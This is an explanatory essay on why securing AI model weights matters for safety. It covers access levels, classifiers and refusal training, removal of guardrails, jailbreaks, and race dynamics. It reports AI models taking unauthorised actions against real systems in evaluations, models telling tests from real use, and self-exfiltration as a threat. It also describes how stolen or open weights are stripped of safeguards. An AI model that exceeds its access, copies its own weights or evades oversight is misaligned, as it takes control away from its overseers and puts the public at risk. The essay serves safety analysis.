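# Information security and AI safety: why preventing model theft matters for safe development

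## Model weights, who can reach them, and what counts as theft

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the computers that hold it, from people who have no right to read, change or destroy it. It matters to AI safety because most of the measures that keep a powerful AI model from doing harm work only while the developer controls who can run and alter the model. Someone who steals a copy can use it without most of them. On this argument, a developer cannot make a dangerous model safe unless it can prevent the model's theft. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) presented an early version of the argument to people working on AI risk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American public policy research organisation RAND, later examined in detail what protection would require.

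### What the weights are

A large language model is a long calculation that turns text into more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers design the structure of the calculation, called the architecture. The weights are the numbers that fill this structure, and a program sets them during training. It feeds the model text, compares each prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and saves the final weights to disk, and these hold whatever the model has learned to do.

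Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can examine the files. The Chinese company DeepSeek published those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists it as dozens of files of 13.9 gigabytes each. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to running the model with a free program called vLLM, puts the total for the first version at about 865 gigabytes. Most of the weights take up half a byte each. If all of them did, the total would be roughly 800 gigabytes, but the rest take up a full byte.

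That is less than a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier models took up terabytes and would grow substantially. It thought this size would help defenders, because very large transfers are easier to notice and block. Storing each weight in fewer bits makes models smaller, which weakens that assumption. It is hard to tell how much this applies to closed models, because their developers rarely publish sizes.

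### Why the file costs so much to make and so little to use

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs have risen since. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The estimate of hours rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague, so the cost estimate could be far off.

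Even a correct figure for the final training run would understate the developer's investment. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A thief who takes the weights gets the product of all that work without paying for it, although most of the lessons learned along the way remain with the developer's staff and in its code and documents.

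Using a finished model costs far less than training it. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI charged $15 per million tokens of output. At that price, the cost of training would buy about 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words. Long tasks cost more, but still little. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5* gave prices between $2.49 and $11.80 for one coding task on three leading models of 2026. Training costs more because it has to process the whole body of text (more than 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and correct the weights, while running the model means calculating only the tokens a user requests. A company with many millions of users does spend heavily on running its models, but a thief with one purpose in mind would not have to.

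RAND says that a thief would still need suitable computers and knowledge of the architecture. The vLLM guide explains how to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a single server with eight data-centre chips. Eight H100s would cost $16 an hour at the $2 per chip that Epoch AI assumed, and the newer chips in the guide probably cost somewhat more. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since many engineers have to know it, one of them could memorise it and leave, and a thief might also work it out from the way the weights are arranged. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, was a little more cautious in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that the weights do not always reveal the full architecture and that the thief would need some skill in machine learning, but he thought both obstacles were minor compared with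 producing the weights.

A stolen closed model would be harder to run than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek wanted other people to run its model, and volunteers wrote software and instructions for them. A thief would have to do that work alone. That would do little more than delay a state or a well-funded company.

### Grades of access

People differ in how much of a model they can reach, and theft is the extreme case. The levels below go from least access to most.

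| Access | What the person can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Using the service | Send requests and read the answers | The weights, the filters, the logs and the power to close the account |
| Using it with reduced safeguards | The same, with some refusals or filters switched off | The weights, the logs and the power to switch the safeguards back on |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Supply examples, from which the developer's machines train an adjusted version | The weights, and the chance to inspect the examples and test the result |
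| Running the weights on one's own machines | Operate the model directly, within a contract or technical locks | Rights under the contract, and whatever the locks enforce |
| Holding a copy | Run, alter, duplicate and pass on the model | At most a legal claim |

An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send requests to a model. OpenAI built one to give outsiders limited use of GPT-3. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to Microsoft, its technology partner, and that other outsiders reached its most capable models through the API.

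The developer loses the most control when the weights leave its machines. Until then, it can withdraw a user's access at any time. Afterward, control depends on someone else's honesty and security. Someone running a model holds a copy only if they can freely read the whole file. RAND points out that most uses do not require this, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that answers requests but resists copying. The same applies to the developer's own staff, most of whom need the model's answers but not the file.

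### Why the debate centres on confidentiality

Security specialists usually divide their task into protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, the standard terms used in the EA Forum's reference page *Information security*. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, and it fails when someone steals a copy of a model's weights. Integrity means that nobody alters the information without permission, and it fails when someone secretly changes the model's behaviour. Availability means that authorised people can get the information when they need it, and it fails when an attack takes the service offline.

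RAND restricted its study to confidentiality, while acknowledging that integrity and availability also matter. The choice is reasonable because a developer can go back to a clean copy after tampering and restore service after an outage, but can't recall weights that strangers have already copied. Weights are also manageable to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can gather on a few secured servers, with research know-how, which is scattered over laptops, chat messages and people's memories. Training data is also a poor candidate for protection, since much of it comes from public sources. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the model's weights.

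Protecting confidentiality limits availability. A secret file is safest on a computer with no network connection, but a company that sells round-the-clock access to its model cannot keep it there. Integrity also matters, because an attacker who changes a model undetected may do great harm without copying anything. Nevo called integrity "a whole additional world" of protection.

### Theft and its neighbours

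Weight theft here means copying a closed model's weights without the developer's permission, whether by an outsider who breaks in or an employee who abuses their access. The clearest case is an intruder who downloads the file from a company's servers. In a related break-in, the hacking group Lapsus$ got into the chip designer Nvidia and leaked its intellectual property. Ladish and Heim found the case telling because early signs suggested the hackers were teenagers.

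In a leak, the weights become public, usually through someone who received them legitimately. RAND counted one case, "arguably two," in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two are Meta's Llama in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither is much evidence of how well a determined defender would do. According to Nevo, Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway.

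Deliberate release also puts a model's weights in outsiders' hands, but the developer chooses it. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was released on April 23, 2026, under the very permissive MIT licence. RAND excludes such models from its study because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. It adds that a developer should consider, before release, whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

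People can also misuse a model or copy some of its abilities without taking its weights. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, somebody used ordinary access to build ChaosGPT, an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. It accomplished little, and the model stayed in OpenAI's hands. This was misuse of a legitimate account, which stronger security around the weights would not have prevented. Distillation also requires only access to a model's answers, which a rival collects in bulk and uses to train its own model. Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax did this with more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. The rival gains some of the original model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

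Self-exfiltration differs from other kinds of theft because the model takes its own weights. For example, a model working as a coding agent inside its developer's data centre, with permission to move files, could copy its weights to a rented server. The developer would lose control of the weights just as it would if a person stole them, but the defences differ, since background checks on staff can't stop software.

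### Safety and security in other industries

Engineers in older industries have long treated safety and security as separate jobs. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) traces this split through fields such as aviation, chemistry, power grids and nuclear energy. Nuclear safety deals with accidents and unintended harm, while nuclear security deals with deliberate harm, and diplomats have negotiated the two separately. The two fields also developed different habits about sharing information, because an honest accident report helps every operator of a similar plant, while a detailed report on a weak fence helps intruders.

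In safety work, the designer tries to minimise expected harm over conditions that vary but do not react to the design, such as the weather an aircraft flies through. In security work, an opponent studies the defence and picks the most damaging attack, as a hijacker might after studying the checks at an airport. The designer therefore has to minimise the worst harm an opponent can cause, which mathematicians call a min-max problem. The same measure can work well for safety and poorly for security. Qi and colleagues observe that refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, reduces accidental harm, but that people who set out to get round it often succeed.

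AI research inherited the division between safety and security. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded work on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work under another programme. Some researchers treat security as part of safety, and others do the reverse.

Qi and colleagues describe how a security failure can become a safety failure. An attacker breaks some property that a system depends on, the system then behaves abnormally, and people outside it are harmed. This is why they call security "oftentimes" a precondition of safety. The hedge is fair, since many breaches harm only the company. Weight theft follows the same chain, except that the stolen model need not malfunction to cause harm, because it may work exactly as built for someone its developer would have refused.

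### How the idea entered the AI safety debate

In a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser recommended careers in information security to people worried about global catastrophes. Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, and Heim, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, gave the reasoning in more detail in May 2022.

They worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they thought could threaten human survival if its developers were careless. They expected states to want AGI, or at least the military and commercial uses that would come before it, and so to send their best hackers after the companies building it and their suppliers. They noted that states would act on a belief that the technology is strategic even if that belief were wrong. A successful theft would help an incautious group build AGI, and the prospect of theft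 would put more pressure on cautious groups to hurry. Defence would take an extraordinary effort because AI systems have so many parts that an attacker can target. They pointed to the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, each with a laptop, and to the Linux kernel's more than 20 million lines of code. They also noted that the Manhattan Project had failed to keep its secrets.

One reader who replied to Ladish and Heim on the forum LessWrong, and who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, doubted that any company could keep out a hostile state without another state's help. The same reader worried that strict security would slow down careful developers and let less careful ones take the lead. Another reader thought that little important research is spread by espionage, but agreed that nobody should let a misaligned AI leak. The objection about espionage has some force when the concern is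 stolen ideas, but less when it is the theft of a finished model, because a thief needs to succeed only once to have the whole model.

RAND's 2023 interim report singled out the weights and listed about 40 distinct ways to steal them. The final report, published in 2024, drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and added a scale of protection levels. Ladish and Heim had earlier feared that a thief would go on to build something dangerous, while Nevo was most concerned that a thief would use what the developer had already built.

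Advocates of open models objected when the interim report came out. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to stop weights from spreading because capable models were already free to download. That is true of published models, and Clinton agreed that they did not pose the risks that worried Anthropic most. But Falcon's argument does not settle what to do about a more capable model that only one company has.

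## Why safeguards stop working once someone else holds the weights

The argument that theft defeats safety has four premises:

1. Many safeguards act only where the developer runs the model.
2. Others are part of the weights, and whoever holds the weights can train them away.
3. A thief has a motive to remove them, and none of the legal or commercial restraints that a developer has.
4. Nobody can recall a copy.

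If all four premises are true, theft makes most of a model's safeguards ineffective. Nevo reached this conclusion in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He said that monitoring stops mattering when the thief runs the model independently, and that the thief can undo any guardrails the developer trained in. But the premises are not equally strong, and some safeguards survive theft better than others.

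The argument matters only for models that would be dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sorts the company's models into two tiers. Weaker models get lighter protections, called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), because Anthropic believes they would add little catastrophic risk even if anyone could use them freely. Models that could give real help with the worst harms get ASL-3, which adds stronger barriers to misuse and stronger protection of the weights. Stealing an ASL-2 model would hurt Anthropic's business, but by the company's assessment, it would do little to endanger anyone else.

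### Safeguards that run beside the model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Both products are built on the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the difference is that Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Those safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic also ran hacking tests with the classifiers set to block requests outright. Fable 5 made no progress, although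 its underlying model was the most capable at such tasks that Anthropic had evaluated. Nobody tried to get round the classifiers in those tests, so the result applies to ordinary users and may not hold for determined ones.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's would also have Mythos 5 and could run it without any vetting. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. The company did the same in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as sharing identical weights. The *System Card* also mentions a "helpful-only" version from the training process that has no safeguards, so a thief who stole it would have none to remove.

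Monitoring and bans also depend on the developer running the model. Some attacks look harmless one request at a time, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days and looks for patterns across requests. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, including by users who had worked with Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. When the requests go to a thief's server, the developer can't monitor them, close the account or learn from the misuse.

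Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and to everyone later. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to organisations that defend important software. It made similar abilities available to the public in June, once it considered the classifiers strong enough. A theft in May would have cut this delay short, though the flaws defenders had already fixed would have stayed fixed.

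A developer can also decide never to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not intend to release an internal model, Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions like it, so the decision is weak evidence that the company thought Model 2 too dangerous. But Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and a thief who copied it could decide whether to release it.

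A developer's last resort is to withdraw a model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after launch, and later restored it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card, attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive. Anthropic could cut off access because customers reached the models through machines that it or its cloud partners controlled, but a stolen copy running on other machines would have kept working.

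A safeguard can work on someone else's machines if their owner cooperates. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and it sends identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's to check that the classifiers block the same content. But a safeguard can also lapse on someone else's machines without any theft. Anthropic makes a version of Claude for national security work, which people with security clearances use on Amazon's classified networks, and the company said in February that it did not monitor that use.

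### Safeguards inside the weights

Refusal training is the best-known safeguard of this kind. It changes the weights, so a thief who steals them also gets the refusals. Whether the second premise holds depends on how hard the refusals are to remove.

The evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone may alter. Nevo said people learned from the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama that such guardrails do not hold. Hobbyists have since taken up removing them. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the community's word for a model altered so that it no longer refuses. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. His company sells protection against such tampering, and the search count includes near-duplicates and small models that could not help anyone do much harm. Even so, the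 number of listings suggests that removal does not take rare skill.

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards quickly. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026) describes a May 2026 Financial Times report in which the newspaper and the AI safety company Alice used a free tool to strip the guardrails from widely used open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes. With its guardrails removed, Google's Gemma 3 answered questions about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. This account is second-hand, and both models were more than a year old at the time. The test also measured how quickly refusals could be removed, not how much harm the altered models could do.

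There is little reason to expect a stolen closed frontier model's safeguards to last much longer than an open-weight model's. The closed model is probably bigger, so altering it would take more computing power, but anyone able to steal it could probably get that. Its developer also has less reason to make the refusals tamper-proof, since it relies heavily on classifiers outside the model. A thief might not even need to alter the weights, and could try jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) on a private machine without anyone tracking the failed attempts. According to Anthropic's February report, many publicly known jailbreaks work on most models that lack classifiers. Mindgard reports that it spent a week on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got instructions for bombs and chemical weapons without retraining the model.

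Developers can also filter the training data, removing texts on a dangerous subject, such as the engineering of pathogens, before training begins so that the model never learns the material. Of the safeguards inside the weights, this one should survive theft best. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens still has the knowledge, so a thief only has to remove the refusals. If the data was filtered, the thief has to supply the knowledge, which means finding the right texts, knowing which ones matter and paying for the extra training. That would stop most amateurs, but a state laboratory already employs people who know the subject, and it could also let the model look up the missing material as it works.

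General ability may also fill some of the gap that filtering leaves. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a problem that matters for gene therapy. The models outperformed sophisticated protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. This suggests that a model could keep some ability in a topic through its general knowledge of biology even if the texts on that topic were removed, though the test did not involve filtering. Hacking is probably even harder to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing a good one.

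Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data also conflicts with the way Anthropic sells its models. Mythos 5 is useful to defenders and biologists because that knowledge is in the weights, and classifiers keep everyone else from getting it. A filtered model would lack the knowledge those users need. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but would then have to protect that model from theft.

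The remaining safeguard is alignment, the attempt to give a model good dispositions in general rather than a list of things to refuse. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude toward values set out in a document called a constitution. These dispositions are also in the weights, so further training can presumably change them, though the evidence that training can remove safeguards comes from work on refusals and is weaker for a model's wider character. A thief planning an attack would want to train away the model's objections but keep its tendency to follow instructions, report its results honestly and work carefully.

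Developers have usually invested in safety measures assuming they would run the model themselves, so those safeguards can stop working once someone steals the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, considered losing these safeguards much worse than losing the intellectual property.

### What a thief would do with the model

The third premise does not apply equally to all thieves. An intelligence service that steals a model for hacking has an obvious reason to remove its refusals. A company that steals one to sell a competing service might keep most of the refusals, because its customers and its own government would object to a chatbot that explains how to make nerve agents.

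People with no harmful purpose can also have a motive to remove safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its investigation as an attack. In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. So most people who hold a copy of the weights will find the refusals a nuisance at some point, and few will have bad intentions.

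The point about restraints is more solid. A developer could lose customers, has to answer to regulators and has a reputation to protect. A criminal group that has already broken the law by stealing the weights commits no more serious an offence by altering them. States are harder to judge. Most lawsuits can't reach them, but a government that stole a model able to help with biological weapons would have its own reasons not to share it. The argument works even if only some thieves lack these restraints, though the size of the danger depends a good deal on how many do.

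In its February report, Anthropic distinguishes two outcomes of model theft. In one, the thief keeps a private copy without safeguards. In the other, the thief makes a version without safeguards widely available and somebody else uses it to build a weapon. Anthropic thinks both are unlikely, and the second more so, because the thief would have to offer the model without the company noticing and getting it shut down. That is reasonable if the thief runs a website with paying customers, since they have to be able to find the site. It is less convincing if the thief shares the files, because a takedown notice can remove the original listing but not the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can't recall a private copy either, and may not know that it exists.

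### Three meanings of "precondition"

Other safeguards matter even before the weights are secure, although people who call security a precondition of safety may mean otherwise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a serious failure that involved no stolen weights and that better protection of the weights would not have prevented. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second such report, gives more detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access, and only their employers had vetted them. The setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the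 conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

Security matters for refusals as well as for safeguards at the point of use, such as classifiers, logs and bans. Refusals are copied along with the stolen file, but the evidence so far suggests they last only minutes after that.

The most defensible version is that security multiplies the value of other measures. A made-up example shows how. Suppose that safeguards stop 95% of the harmful use that people would otherwise make of a model, that the chance of theft is 20%, and that after a theft the safeguards stop nothing. Expected harmful use, as a share of what would happen with no safeguards at all, is then

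0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24, or 24%.

Most of that 24% comes from theft. Improving the safeguards so that they stop 99% lowers the total only to 20.8%, while halving the chance of theft without changing the safeguards lowers it to 14.5%.

The same calculation can be written in terms of the share of harm prevented, which is the chance of no theft times the share of harm that safeguards stop, or 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Because the two numbers are multiplied, the value of each measure depends on the other. If theft were certain, perfect safeguards would prevent nothing, and the claim that nothing else matters would be true, at least for misuse. Preventing theft would likewise be pointless if the safeguards stopped nothing, since anyone could do the same harm through an ordinary account.

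Anthropic's policies reflect this. Its 2025 document on ASL-3 protections paired measures against misuse with protection of the weights. Its February report recommends that if a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should have to make a strong case that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights.

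The example has a weak point, which is the assumption that a thief would serve every misuser. A spy agency would not open a shop. Suppose instead that the thief's copy reaches only some of the people who want to do harm, while the others still have to use the developer's service and face its safeguards. Write *s* for the share of harmful use that the safeguards stop, *p* for the chance of theft and *q* for the share of misusers that the thief serves. Expected harmful use becomes

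(1 − *s*) + *p* × *q* × *s*.

The first term is the harmful use that gets past the safeguards with or without a theft. The second is the harmful use that the safeguards would have stopped if no copy had been stolen. When *q* is 1, the result is again 24%.

| Measures in place | Thief serves every misuser | Thief serves one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 95%, theft risk 20% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
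| Safeguards stop 99%, theft risk 20% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| Safeguards stop 95%, theft risk 10% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Safeguards stop 99%, theft risk 10% | 10.9% | 2.0% |

When the thief serves only one misuser in ten, improving the safeguards becomes the better investment. It cuts harmful use by more than half, while halving the risk of theft barely reduces it. With these numbers, the two measures reduce harmful use equally when the thief serves about 39% of misusers.

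Theft by a state still matters. Misusers differ enormously in the harm they can do, so *q* should measure the share of potential harm rather than the number of people. A state that keeps the model to itself is only one misuser, but it may have laboratories, trained hackers and an army. Anthropic also thinks well-resourced groups are the ones an unprotected Mythos 5 would help significantly. A careless criminal gang that stole the model might spread it to many more people, most of them incompetent. Nobody has good figures for any of this, and the arithmetic shows only which unknown matters most.

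Stronger safeguards may also raise the risk of theft, which the calculation leaves out. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other routes to the model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder. In the original example, where the thief serves everyone, the gain from raising safeguards from 95% to 99% would vanish if doing so also raised the chance of theft from 20% to a little over 23%. A developer that strengthens its safeguards therefore has some reason to strengthen its security at the same time.

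### If safeguards already leak

One might object that jailbreaks get past the safeguards anyway, so a thief gains little that a patient user couldn't get. This objection has some support, because preventing theft reduces harm less when safeguards are weaker. If safeguards stopped only half of harmful use, halving a 20% risk of theft would lower the expected share that gets through from 60% to 55%. That is a gain of 5 points, compared with 9.5 if safeguards stopped 95%.

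Refusals alone are a weak safeguard. Classifiers have done much better, although most of the evidence comes from the company that sells them. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a class of dangerous questions, and says that an average of more than 100 hackers a month have looked for one since May 2025. It had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of no public one. Testers had found some privately, and Anthropic admitted that fixing them took longer than it had hoped. For Fable 5, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress toward one in a brief first attempt.

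Even a good jailbreak is less useful to an attacker than a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic assumes that an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. During that time the company might patch the jailbreak or notice the account, and most of the jailbreaks it has studied seem to make the model's answers worse. A stolen copy would give full-quality answers for as long as the thief had computers to run it on. If one long session were enough to plan the whole project, a jailbreak would come much closer to a stolen copy in usefulness, and Anthropic concedes that it has no confident view on whether one session would be enough.

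### If the model itself is the danger

The other objection concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A company could fully protect a misaligned model from theft and still have a dangerous system running in its own data centre.

Recent incidents support this, though none involved a stolen model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In separate tests, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions against real targets. rud.is reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten of those runs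 a model acted against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

The evaluators had deliberately switched off the safeguards and set the models hacking tasks, so careless testing partly explains the incidents. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) doubted that the company would notice something worse, since it had missed the three break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities.

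The objection shows that security is not enough for safety, but the four premises support a different claim. Thiergart, who accepts both claims, thinks strong containment can temporarily keep a misaligned model from copying itself or taking over a data centre, but that no containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. In her view, security gives researchers time to find something better.

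Findings about a model's flaws help only the people who apply them. A developer that discovers a flaw in a model it still controls can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. If someone has already stolen a copy, the copy has the same flaw, and the thief may not know about it. The thief probably has fewer people looking for such problems, lacks the developer's test results, and has already disturbed the model's dispositions through hasty retraining. Stealing a misaligned model could therefore be worse than stealing a well-behaved one, even if the thief means no harm.

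## How much time keeping a model from others can buy

Theft may also make a careful developer hurry, as Ladish and Heim feared. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause to investigate a worrying test result. If a rival steals its best model, the company loses its lead and may decide that it can no longer pause without falling behind.

### The race argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build AGI within a few years and then use it for AI research. Each model would help design a better one, which would do the research even faster, a feedback loop he calls an intelligence explosion. He most fears the theft of the model that could start it. China could immediately use the stolen copy for its own AI research, which would erase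 any American lead. He thought stealing GPT-4, by contrast, would not have helped China much.

In his view, a lead gives developers time for safety work. A lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, while one to two months would mean racing through the intelligence explosion with no room for caution. Developers could use the margin for six more months of alignment research, for instance, or to build defences after somebody invents a new weapon of mass destruction. He bases these durations on his own judgment rather than on past cases.

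*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario based on a similar fear. An American company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has been about six months behind. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain notices the transfer, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition forces around Taiwan.

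A scenario can show how theft and escalation might fit together, but it is not evidence that they would. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group says its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Its later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also has a lagging Chinese company steal the leader's weights, which shows that the group finds such a theft plausible but is little evidence of anything else.

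In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same rivalry but doubt that any state could keep a decisive lead, because they expect rivals to sabotage a project that looked likely to win. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still want model weights strongly protected, largely to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups. That reason for security would hold even if no lead lasted long enough for safety work.

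### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

Some leaders do hold back models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) described some American companies as slowing their releases over security risks. But a company can delay a release while continuing its research at full speed. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public, uses thousands of copies of it to develop a successor, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts its alignment methods.

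The problem is worse for Aschenbrenner because he says most AI companies reject even basic security measures that require any sacrifice. A company that won't accept a small slowdown for security seems unlikely to accept a large one for alignment. He wants the government to take over much of the security work, and it could also order companies to wait. But it might not, since in his account its main reason for getting involved is to beat China.

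The leader's margin also depends on its nearest rival, which may not be the thief. In the AI Futures Project's later story, OpenBrain is about a month ahead of its American competitors and more than six months ahead of DeepCent. If DeepCent steals the weights, OpenBrain loses only about a month of margin, because its American competitors were already that close. The larger gap would matter if the US government were deciding to slow down, because it could make every American company wait but not Chinese ones.

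### Escalation and balance

Guarding a lead may intensify the competition. Deogin (2024) argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* that presenting AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Deogin also faults Aschenbrenner for barely considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international collaboration. A critique in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that if superintelligence is only three years away, governments can justify nearly anything to get there first. They might nationalise companies or restrict foreign researchers, stifling the collaboration that safety research needs.

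These criticisms apply more to how Aschenbrenner argues for security than to security itself. A developer can protect its weights from criminals without claiming that the fate of the free world depends on it. His full programme is harder to defend, because data centres guarded like military bases, with security-cleared researchers working in sealed rooms, would look much like a weapons project to a rival. But leaving the weights exposed also risks escalation, as the retaliation in *AI 2027* illustrates.

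There is some logic to the view that a stolen copy could steady the balance of power between two cautious states with similar resources. If one were about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack first, and having the same model would remove that reason. The argument weakens with each additional thief, and Aschenbrenner expects Russia, Iran and North Korea to try to steal models too. He points out that countries work hard to keep nuclear weapons from rogue states even when their own arsenals are far larger.

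The thief might also handle the model badly. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people considering work on the problem, lists the outcomes that are most important to avoid. In one, a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, runs it without proper safeguards and loses control of the result. A government that stole the model because it feared falling behind would be under pressure to skip those safeguards. If fear of a monopoly makes the situation unstable, inspections or shared test results would address that fear with less risk than a theft.

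### What a thief with fewer chips would gain

A shortage of computing power limits some uses of a stolen model much more than others. A hacking team needs little, since a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs on a single server. Research needs far more, because copies of the model have to run experiments to test their ideas.

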